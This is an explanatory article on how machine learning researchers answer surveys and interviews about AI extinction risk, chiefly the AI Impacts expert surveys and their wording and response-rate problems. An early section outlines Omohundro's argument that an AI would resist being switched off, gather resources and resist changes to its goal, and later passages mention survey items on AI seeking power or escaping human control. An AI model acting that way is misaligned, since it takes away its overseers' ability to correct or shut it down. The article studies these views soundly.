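# How machine learning researchers respond to extinction-risk framing in surveys and interviews

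## What extinction-risk framing is and whose reactions have been studied

Extinction-risk framing means presenting the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a chance that AI will end humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. Other framings focus on biased decisions, false information, lost jobs or misuse by criminals. Since 2016, a small number of surveys and interview studies have put the extinction claim to machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

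Extinction-risk framing is usually the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second half of that phrase broadens the event considerably to include a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens, so a researcher's answer is not strictly the probability that everyone dies.

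The best-known example of the framing is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify a probability, date or mechanism, so signatories could put the risk at 1% or 50%, and could fear a system that escapes control or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

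The Center for AI Safety labels each signatory either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, are listed as scientists. So is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is listed under "Other Notable Figures" with a congressman and several climate scholars. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", though its text also lists philosophers, economists and physicists among the supporters. It also notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The list is good evidence that some very eminent researchers take the claim seriously, but it doesn't show what share of researchers do, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and chose not to sign.

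### The two arguments

Studies that go beyond asking for a number usually put one or both of two arguments to researchers.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend and not merely what they specified. The AI Impacts surveys use a version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. For example, a hospital might set a scheduling system to maximise operations per week without including surgeons' rest hours in the objective. Because each hour of rest removed makes room for slightly more surgery, the system would cut rest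 to the lowest level the rules allow. It would do this without malfunctioning, and a better optimiser would find the extreme schedule faster, which is why people who worry about this problem expect more capable systems to make it worse.

The argument from instrumental incentives concerns what a system would do to protect its goal, whatever the goal is. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early statement of it. In outline:

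1. A system has a goal and can predict the results of its own actions.
2. It predicts that if someone switches it off, the goal is less likely to come about.
3. By its own measure, then, staying on beats being off. This holds for almost any goal, including a harmless one.
4. The same reasoning favours gaining resources, which help with most goals, and resisting changes to the goal itself.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A researcher can therefore accept all four steps and still disagree, because they expect engineers to counteract the drives.

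The combined argument is that if designers give a system a slightly wrong goal, the system has reason to stop them from fixing it. For this to lead to extinction, someone would also have to build a system capable enough for the incentives to matter, the safeguards would have to fail, and the failure would have to spread until no one could reverse it.

### Four populations

Summaries of this research often refer to "AI experts", which can mean any of four groups of people.

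Authors at machine learning conferences are the easiest group to sample, because published papers list their names and often their email addresses. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, draws its respondents from this group. Most of them came to machine learning through ordinary academic or industrial research, not through communities organised around AI risk.

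The AI safety community consists of people whose work or social network centres on reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Some studies deliberately focus on this group. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about which beliefs their community shares.

Staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to reach. The public evidence, including the 2023 statement, represents executives more than other staff, and a chief executive's signature is weak evidence of what the engineers think.

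"AI experts" can also mean a deliberate mix of groups. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, of whom about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. On a five-point scale rating whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the industry respondents 3.57. With a gap that size, the result for "experts" depends heavily on how many of each group are in the sample.

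The groups also overlap. Grace and colleagues thank some ESPAI respondents by name, including Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Recruitment matters even within one project. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, from a set of interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, notes that five individually selected interviewees had thought about alignment "uncommonly much" and that the conference authors' arguments were generally less developed.

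### Five kinds of response

A researcher who encounters the claim that AI could cause human extinction can assign it a probability, agree or disagree with an argument for it, rank the risk against other problems, change their own work, or decline to engage. Most studies record only one or two of these responses, which may not be enough to infer the others.

A researcher who accepts the arguments for extinction risk may still give it a lower probability than one who doesn't. Suppose a researcher finds both arguments sound, but gives a 50% chance that anyone builds such a system this century, a 20% chance that safeguards then fail, and a 20% chance that the failure proves permanent. Multiplying the three gives 2%. A colleague who thinks the arguments are muddled might still answer 10%, out of general unease about a powerful technology.

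After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54% of the respondents Grace and colleagues asked called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Someone can think a danger is overstated and still want it looked into, so the two answers can be compatible, but either figure alone would be misleading.

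It is even harder to predict what researchers will do at work from what they say. Gates (2022) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that, five to six months after the interviews, 15% of researchers said the conversation had led them to take some new action in their work. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Gates suspects that many people took the question about interest to be asking whether they had the freedom and the right skills to fit an alignment project into their existing research.

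Declining to engage is the least informative response. Someone who deletes a survey invitation may think the subject is absurd, may be worried about it but too busy to answer, or may delete all such invitations.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the headline figures in this literature are medians or means, and for questions about extinction the two can be far apart. Here are ten invented answers to a question about the probability of extinction, in per cent and in order:

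0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50, 80

The median is the middle of the ordered list, which here is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of answers, 164 ÷ 10, or 16.4%. Two people's answers account for 130 of the 164 points. If each had answered 10%, the mean would fall to 5.4% and the median would stay at 5%. The median describes a respondent in the middle of the group, while the mean is pulled up by the most worried. Another common summary is the share of people at or above some threshold, and four of these ten gave at least 10%. All three figures are correct, but a writer can make the same ten people sound calm or alarmed by choosing which one to report. The real data are similar, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the extinction question in the 2023 ESPAI round.

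The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, was 15% in that round. A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but its result can be wrong if people who answer differ in opinion from people who don't, an error called non-response bias. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited and 300 of them are worried about extinction. If 45 of the worried and 105 of the others reply, the survey correctly finds that 30% are worried. If 75 from each group reply, it finds 50%. The response rate is 15% in both cases, so telling them apart requires independent information about the people who didn't reply.

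A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. It can occur with questions on any topic, whereas extinction-risk framing is a way of presenting AI risk. Researchers usually detect a framing effect by splitting respondents at random, giving each half a different version of the question and comparing the results.

Questions can also be prompted or open. A prompted question names an outcome and asks for a judgement about it, as the ESPAI extinction question does. An open question lets respondents name their own concern. A researcher who had never thought about extinction will still answer a prompted question with a number, so an answer of 5% doesn't show that the respondent was already thinking about it. The same researcher may write about surveillance when asked an open question about what worries them about AI, even if they would give extinction a probability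 above zero.

### Polls before 2016

In 1973, long before ESPAI, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Later polls, mostly small or taken at specialised meetings, focused on when machines would match human abilities.

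*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the most substantial poll of this period, a short questionnaire sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. They instead defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. ESPAI later used the same name for a harder standard, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so dates from the two are not directly comparable. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for an even chance of HLMI. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very late dates raised the mean. Both figures exclude seven people who ticked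 "never" for the even chance.

Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom add these to conclude that experts see a 31% chance of a bad outcome. Because these are means, a few very worried respondents could have raised them. The makeup of the group surveyed is a bigger problem.

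| Group | Replies | Response rate | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 21% | 8% |

Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise or host. The most-cited authors, the closest group here to mainstream technical researchers, gave existential catastrophe a probability one third as high as the artificial general intelligence group did. "About one in three" is a fair summary of the pooled answers but not of the technical groups' answers.

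Müller and Bostrom worried that people who did not answer their survey might hold different views from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," so the results leave out his opinion. To check whether other non-respondents agreed with him, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did, and their dates for high-level machine intelligence gave no sign that non-respondents expected it later. But three answers are far too few to settle the matter, and the 25 people who still did not answer are the ones most likely to have agreed with Dreyfus.

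## The AI Impacts surveys: the probabilities researchers give when asked

Müller and Bostrom recruited mostly through conferences that one of them had helped to run, while AI Impacts recruits for ESPAI from publication lists. It looks for the email addresses of researchers who published at certain leading machine learning venues in a given year and writes to them individually, whether or not they have any interest in the long-term future of AI.

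The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on researchers who had published at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2022 AI Impacts contacted a random half of them. In 2023 it contacted every author it could reach from those two conferences, three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Adding venues could have changed the results by itself, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the full sample.

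For that round they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Before the main mailing, they ran a pilot that offered $50 to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes. The payment is meant to bring in people who don't much care about the subject and would otherwise ignore the email.

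AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents. The other 2024 figures below come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

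### Why so few people answer each question

The median extinction estimate in the 2022 ESPAI is based on 149 answers, though the survey had 738 respondents. Most of those who didn't answer the question never saw it. ESPAI has more questions than one person would sit through, so AI Impacts gives most of them to a random fraction of respondents.

Respondents to the 2023 survey did not all get the same questions. Some estimated when HLMI will be feasible, while others first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then when they could replace workers in every occupation. Because the questions were assigned at random, each group is a fair sample of everyone who responded, though small groups give noisier results.

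Few people skip the questions they see. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, reports that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. That year AI Impacts also asked every respondent who completed the survey two questions about outcomes as severe as extinction, and 97% of all respondents answered the first and 95% the second. Grace thus corrects the belief that only a handful of people answered about extinction.

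### The four questions about catastrophe

All respondents get the same first question. They are to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and say how good or bad they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answer by dividing 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of the last.

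The second is about extinction itself and comes near the end of the survey. In 2023 it had three versions, and each respondent saw one:

- **The main version**, which about half of respondents saw, asks how likely "future AI advances" are to bring about human extinction, or severe disempowerment that is just as permanent.
- **The loss-of-control version** names a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". About a quarter saw it.
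- **The 100-year version** repeats the main one and adds "within the next 100 years". About a quarter saw this one too, and AI Impacts did not ask it in 2022.

The main version covers every route from AI to catastrophe, including a war fought with autonomous weapons or a virus that terrorists design with an AI system's help. The loss-of-control version leaves out disasters in which the AI does just what its users want, and the 100-year version leaves out anything later than the early 2120s. Each therefore covers only part of what the main version covers, so a consistent person who answered all three would never give either one a higher probability than the main version. No respondent saw more than one version, but in both 2022 and 2023 the group shown the loss-of-control version gave the highest answers, so the wording clearly affects the answers to some extent.

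The general question differs from all three because it assumes HLMI will exist. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever be built has to set that doubt aside, whereas the same doubt can lower their answers to the extinction questions. "Extremely bad" is also a broader category than extinction or severe disempowerment. Someone might count a very long and brutal dictatorship as extremely bad even if they expected people to overthrow it eventually.

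### The answers in each round

The first table gives the size of each round and the probability that respondents assigned to an extremely bad outcome in the general question.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 350 | above 15% | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | above 11% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
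| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | – | – | – |

Two of the entries are inferences. For 2016, Grace and colleagues list 259 answers to one question about timing and 97 to its alternative, which suggests that about 350 people answered in total. In 2023 they contacted more than three times as many people as in 2022, so the 738 replies in 2022 imply a response rate above 11%. The second table covers the extinction questions, for which published results begin in 2022. A dash in either table marks a figure missing from the accounts of the survey named above.

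| Version | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Main | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| Main | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| All three pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

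For 2023, Grace and colleagues give the shares in the last column as a range across the three versions, from 41.2% to 51.4%. The upper figure must belong to the loss-of-control version, because it was the only one with a median as high as 10%, which means that at least half of the group answered 10% or more.

In 2023 the general question and the main extinction question had the same median, but the mean was 9% for the general question and 16.2% for the extinction question. The means differ because of the respondents who gave high probabilities. On the general question, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of 25% or more, while on the main extinction question roughly a quarter answered 19% or more. The general question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may make it harder to give any one of them a high probability, though the survey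 can't show whether that is the reason.

Researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median extinction probability of 5%. The median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Respondents who said they had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about them little. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, but Grace and colleagues point out that people who are already worried also have more reason to think about it.

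Another comparison in their preprint, also by amount of thought, is best not relied on. In it, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, against 34% of those who had thought little. But a second table lists the first group's median for the same outcome as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of the group answered above 10%. Unless the two tables divide respondents differently, at least one of them contains a mistake.

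### What a median of 5% means

The 5% in the 2023 result is the median probability that respondents gave for human extinction, so at least half of them answered 5% or more. People often misread it as a share of researchers and report that "5% of AI researchers expect human extinction". Most people who answer 5% don't expect extinction in the ordinary sense of the word, since they think there is a 95% chance that it won't happen.

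The median doesn't show how many researchers expect the outcome. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reused the 2023 answers to the main version as a human comparison for AI systems. The middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. One respondent in twenty therefore gave about 70% or more, so at least that share thought the outcome more likely than not. The misreading is thus fairly close to a true statement by accident, which may be one reason it survives. The same reading of the 2024 median of 10% would be wrong, because a doubled median doesn't imply that twice as many people expect disaster.

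In 2023, the typical respondent saw about a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. AI Impacts prefers to say "at least 5%". Grace defends this wording by pointing out that the version of the question limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%, and the chance over all future time can't be smaller than the chance over the next century.

These answers don't establish how large the danger is. Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. The spread of answers is another reason for caution, because if one researcher answers 0% and another 70%, at most one can be close to the truth. Averaging the answers could give a fairly accurate estimate if the errors cancelled out, as they tend to when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but it is less clear that they would here, since the event is unprecedented and many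 respondents have read the same things. In the AI Impacts document, Grace makes a more modest case for the numbers, which is that even if every forecast is wrong, the survey refutes the frequent assumption or claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

The general question can show that a researcher is both hopeful and fearful. For example, a researcher might give 15% to extremely good, 40% to on balance good, 25% to neutral, 12% to on balance bad and 8% to extremely bad. This researcher is an optimist, giving good outcomes 55% in total and bad ones 20%, but also sees an 8% chance of something like human extinction.

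Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 nearly two thirds of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Overall, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which works out to about 33% of all respondents. In total, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about 57% of this group were optimists. Of the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

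Two thirds of the machine learning researchers surveyed expect AI to turn out well, and more than half see a real chance of catastrophe. About a third of the sample falls into both groups, so it's a mistake to sort researchers into hopeful and fearful camps based on one answer.

Many respondents were also sceptical of other people's worries. Grace and colleagues asked a random group of 671 to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 10.7% "almost entirely", a total of 54.7%. Since 57.8% of the whole sample gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, at least one respondent in eight must hold both views. The two are compatible, since a researcher may think that the public got its fears from films and still have a different, more technical reason for giving 5%. The question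 didn't specify whose concerns, and Grace and colleagues suggest that many respondents had the general public in mind.

### Whether researchers became more worried

Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median answer to the main extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, whereas it would have roughly doubled if researchers had all become twice as worried.

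The difference has a lot to do with round numbers. People who estimate a probability like this tend to say 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, and hardly anyone says 7%. In 2023 so many chose 5% that, as AI Impacts notes, the answer 45% of the way up the ordered list of extinction answers was 5%, the same as the answer halfway up. A median in such data stays still while opinion shifts around it and then jumps from one round number to the next. Suppose 100 researchers answer like this:

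| Answer | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 people | 30 people |
| 5% | 21 people | 19 people |
| 10% | 29 people | 31 people |
| 50% | 20 people | 20 people |

In the first survey, the 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. In the second, two people have moved from 5% to 10%, so the 50th and 51st answers are both 10% and the median has doubled. The mean has risen from 14.25% to 14.35%.

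The published figures suggest that the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose by roughly three to seven percentage points between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 that share was 51.4% for the loss-of-control version of the question and between 41.2% and 50% for each of the other two. Weighting each version by its number of answers gives a combined share of between 44% and 48%. Portfolio reports 51% for 2024. Chance could produce a three-point difference between surveys of this size, but is unlikely to produce a seven-point one. The mean for all three versions together rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%, which also suggests a small increase that is probably not due to chance alone.

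Even a real increase in the answers wouldn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because ESPAI doesn't follow the same people from round to round. The 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022 and the 2024 survey to people who had published in 2023, so newcomers to the field could account for a change in the answers. The response rate also fell, from 14% to 10% of all addresses on the list (the published 2023 rate of 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work). AI Impacts then removed nearly a quarter of the 2024 replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, while the 2023 paper describes corrections to faulty answers but no comparable removal of respondents. Any of these differences could plausibly change a median that was already close to changing.

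The earlier rounds are another reason not to make too much of one jump. From 2022 to 2023, answers to the main extinction question barely changed, while on the general question the share who gave 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. That drop was larger than the 2024 rise. Over the same period, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, and in the 2024 round it moved again, to 2042. The 2023 answers were no more pessimistic than those of 2022, which suggests that expecting HLMI sooner did not make researchers more afraid of it.

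At most, these rounds show that the typical respondent has given a figure of 5% or 10% throughout, with perhaps a slight rise at the end of 2024. They can't show what researchers made of the events of 2025 and 2026. The fourth round's answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors also think it probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier companies, which publish less and less at the six venues.

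### Pace of progress and safety research

ESPAI also asks what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". In 2023, 34.7% chose a slower pace, 26.9% the current one and 38.4% a faster one. In 2024 the figures were 34%, 29% and 34%. The total share who preferred a slower pace barely changed, but the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

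Respondents' views on the speed of AI progress are only loosely connected to their answers on extinction. In 2024, 51% gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 34% wanted slower progress, so at least one in six gave 10% or more without preferring a slowdown. Perhaps they think faster progress in medicine is worth the risk, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it, but they weren't asked for their reasons. Respondents were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a careful country or company would fall behind a careless one. Someone could therefore honestly answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose every actual proposal for a pause.

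In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 published researchers online and asked more directly about slowing down. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost four in ten thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. The sample is too small, and the question too different, to tell whether opinion has shifted since ESPAI's fourth round.

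Respondents agree far more about safety research. In 2023, 70% said that society should prioritise it more, and in 2024, 72% did. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 share was higher than in earlier surveys but only slightly above that of 2022, so the large public argument about AI risk in 2023 seems to have had little effect on that share.

But the survey defines safety research very broadly. The definition covers any AI-related research that is "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. The examples include research on long-term existential risks, but also making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) and policy research on how to spread the benefits of AI. In 2023 some respondents saw a version with one more example, on finding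 and reducing bias in AI models, and their answers were practically the same as everyone else's. A researcher who considers extinction far-fetched could easily support more safety research because they want models that hospitals can trust. The 70% is good evidence that machine learning researchers want more work on the risks of AI in general, but it doesn't show how many of them want more work on extinction.

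## How wording and participation affect the survey numbers

ESPAI's median extinction estimates of 5% and 10% come from a minority of the invited researchers, who answered questions that AI Impacts wrote. Critics have objected to both the sample and the questions. Katja Grace replied to most of the objections in an FAQ on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025. That month, the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a version of the 2023 results that reports how many people opened the survey and how many finished it.

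### Questions that take the framing for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objects to the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that once respondents assume this, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the questions but thought the survey focused on how much people should worry and neglected careful analysis of the risks.

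Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told the magazine that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He also thinks such vague talk draws attention away from more urgent problems that AI is already causing.

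Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds in the *FAQ* that the survey covers more than extinction. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and the direct extinction question came near the end.

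The results don't suggest that the features Dietterich and van Erven criticise pushed the answers up. Only the general question tells respondents to assume HLMI, and its mean was lower than that of the main extinction question. If the assumption had raised the answers, the general question should have had the higher mean, though the two questions also differ in format, so this isn't a clean test. On van Erven's point about mechanism, people who saw the loss-of-control version, which names a cause, gave higher probabilities than people who saw the version without one.

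In 2023, AI Impacts also asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Grace and colleagues report that only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median answer below an even chance. That trait is central to a prominent argument for extinction risk. This result fits the 5% fairly well, since someone who thinks power-seeking is possible but unlikely, and who expects that people would often stop it, could easily give disaster a small probability.

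The objection is stronger as a criticism of the survey's emphasis. AI Impacts asks every respondent about extinction-level outcomes twice, so each survey leads to headlines about extinction, even if the respondents mostly worry about something else.

Some critics connect the emphasis to money. AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it goes to respondents. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 to reduce bias and then reintroduce it. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that someone adjusted the results, especially as the anonymised data are public,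 but a weaker one to the suggestion that funders' interests affect which surveys exist.

### How many researchers refuse

Dietterich, a very senior researcher, read and understood the questions but refused to answer because he thought doing so would lend support to a framing he rejects. His refusal is evidence of how researchers react to that framing, but it isn't reflected in the survey's probabilities.

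Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also got an invitation and didn't respond. She criticized the survey, mostly for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, but told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She and Dietterich would both be counted as non-respondents, though their reasons differed.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could quickly explain why. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent certain consequences of such research. The consequences they feared were advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts concludes that objections of this sort might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace considers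 even that unlikely. The poll can't really support any figure. Even if the twelve were a random sample, two out of twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and people who bother to explain a refusal probably aren't typical of people who refuse.

Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened their 2023 survey and 492 of them answered nothing. They could look at three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentions human extinction. So at most 492 people, under 3% of the researchers whose addresses worked, looked at the questions on the survey site and left without answering, and many of them were presumably busy.

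If all 492 people who left did so in protest and would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero, counting them would lower the share giving it at least 5% from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This very unfavourable assumption would noticeably change the survey's result but not reverse it.

Researchers who object to the survey's slant can also decline without opening it. Dietterich said the questions had the same slant "as in previous years", and others who remembered an earlier round could have deleted the email because they expected the same. About 82% of the researchers AI Impacts reached never opened the survey, and nobody knows how many of them had this objection.

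### Whether worried researchers answer more often

In the 2023 round, 2,778 people responded and 15,681 others with working addresses didn't, so the median for everyone invited depends mainly on what the nonrespondents think. Among respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The table below shows what that share would be for everyone invited under different assumptions about those who didn't respond.

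| Non-respondents who would give at least 5% | Everyone invited who would give at least 5% | Median for everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, the same as respondents | 58% | 5% or more |
| 49% | 50% | 5%, only just |
| 30% | 34% | below 5% |
| 0% | 9% | below 5%, possibly zero |

A gap of nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents is therefore enough to bring the median to the verge of falling below 5%. The gap would have to be much bigger for the median to be practically zero, but non-respondents wouldn't have to be unanimous. If 59% of them put the risk at practically zero, the median for everyone invited would be practically zero, whatever the respondents wrote.

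The response rate can't rule out participation bias. AI Impacts argues that its 15% rate is ordinary, citing an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect around 10%. It also cites a University College London survey of AI researchers that got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have an ordinary amount of bias, so the evidence against a large bias has to come from indirect checks.

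One check is whether people could choose to answer a survey because of its topic, since an audience that does so can look very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered when the organisers asked them an adapted version of ESPAI's main extinction question.

In the 2026 paper, the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The adapted question offered bands instead of a blank for a number, added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and was asked more than two years after the ESPAI round. The audience also weren't mainly published AI researchers. Self-selection is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the gap, though probably a large one.

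AI Impacts tries to prevent this with its vague invitation. Recipients may still recognize the survey, because the emails include some of the researchers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds. When Grace varied the affiliations and logos in 2022, response rates before reminders stayed at 8% to 9%. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. In 2024, four respondents named her in their written comments. Familiarity with AI Impacts could attract supporters and, as Dietterich's case shows, keep critics away.

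Drop-out is easier to measure. In 2023, 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and another 5%, also among the least worried, skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%.

The same argument doesn't rule out dropout bias in the 2022 round, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. If the 202 who left were all unworried, the true median that year could have been well below 5%. But the extinction questions come late in the survey, so if many unworried people had left, the 2022 answers should have been clearly higher than the 2023 answers. The means for the main version were 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, which is some evidence against a large bias.

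Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The groups differed in several ways:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but industry and academic respondents gave the same median for extinction.
- Women were 66% as common. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of either group.
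- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Mitchell had guessed that the survey would attract junior people, and this suggests she was right, but seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. Respondents who took their first degree there gave a higher median for extinction, so correcting for this would push the result up.

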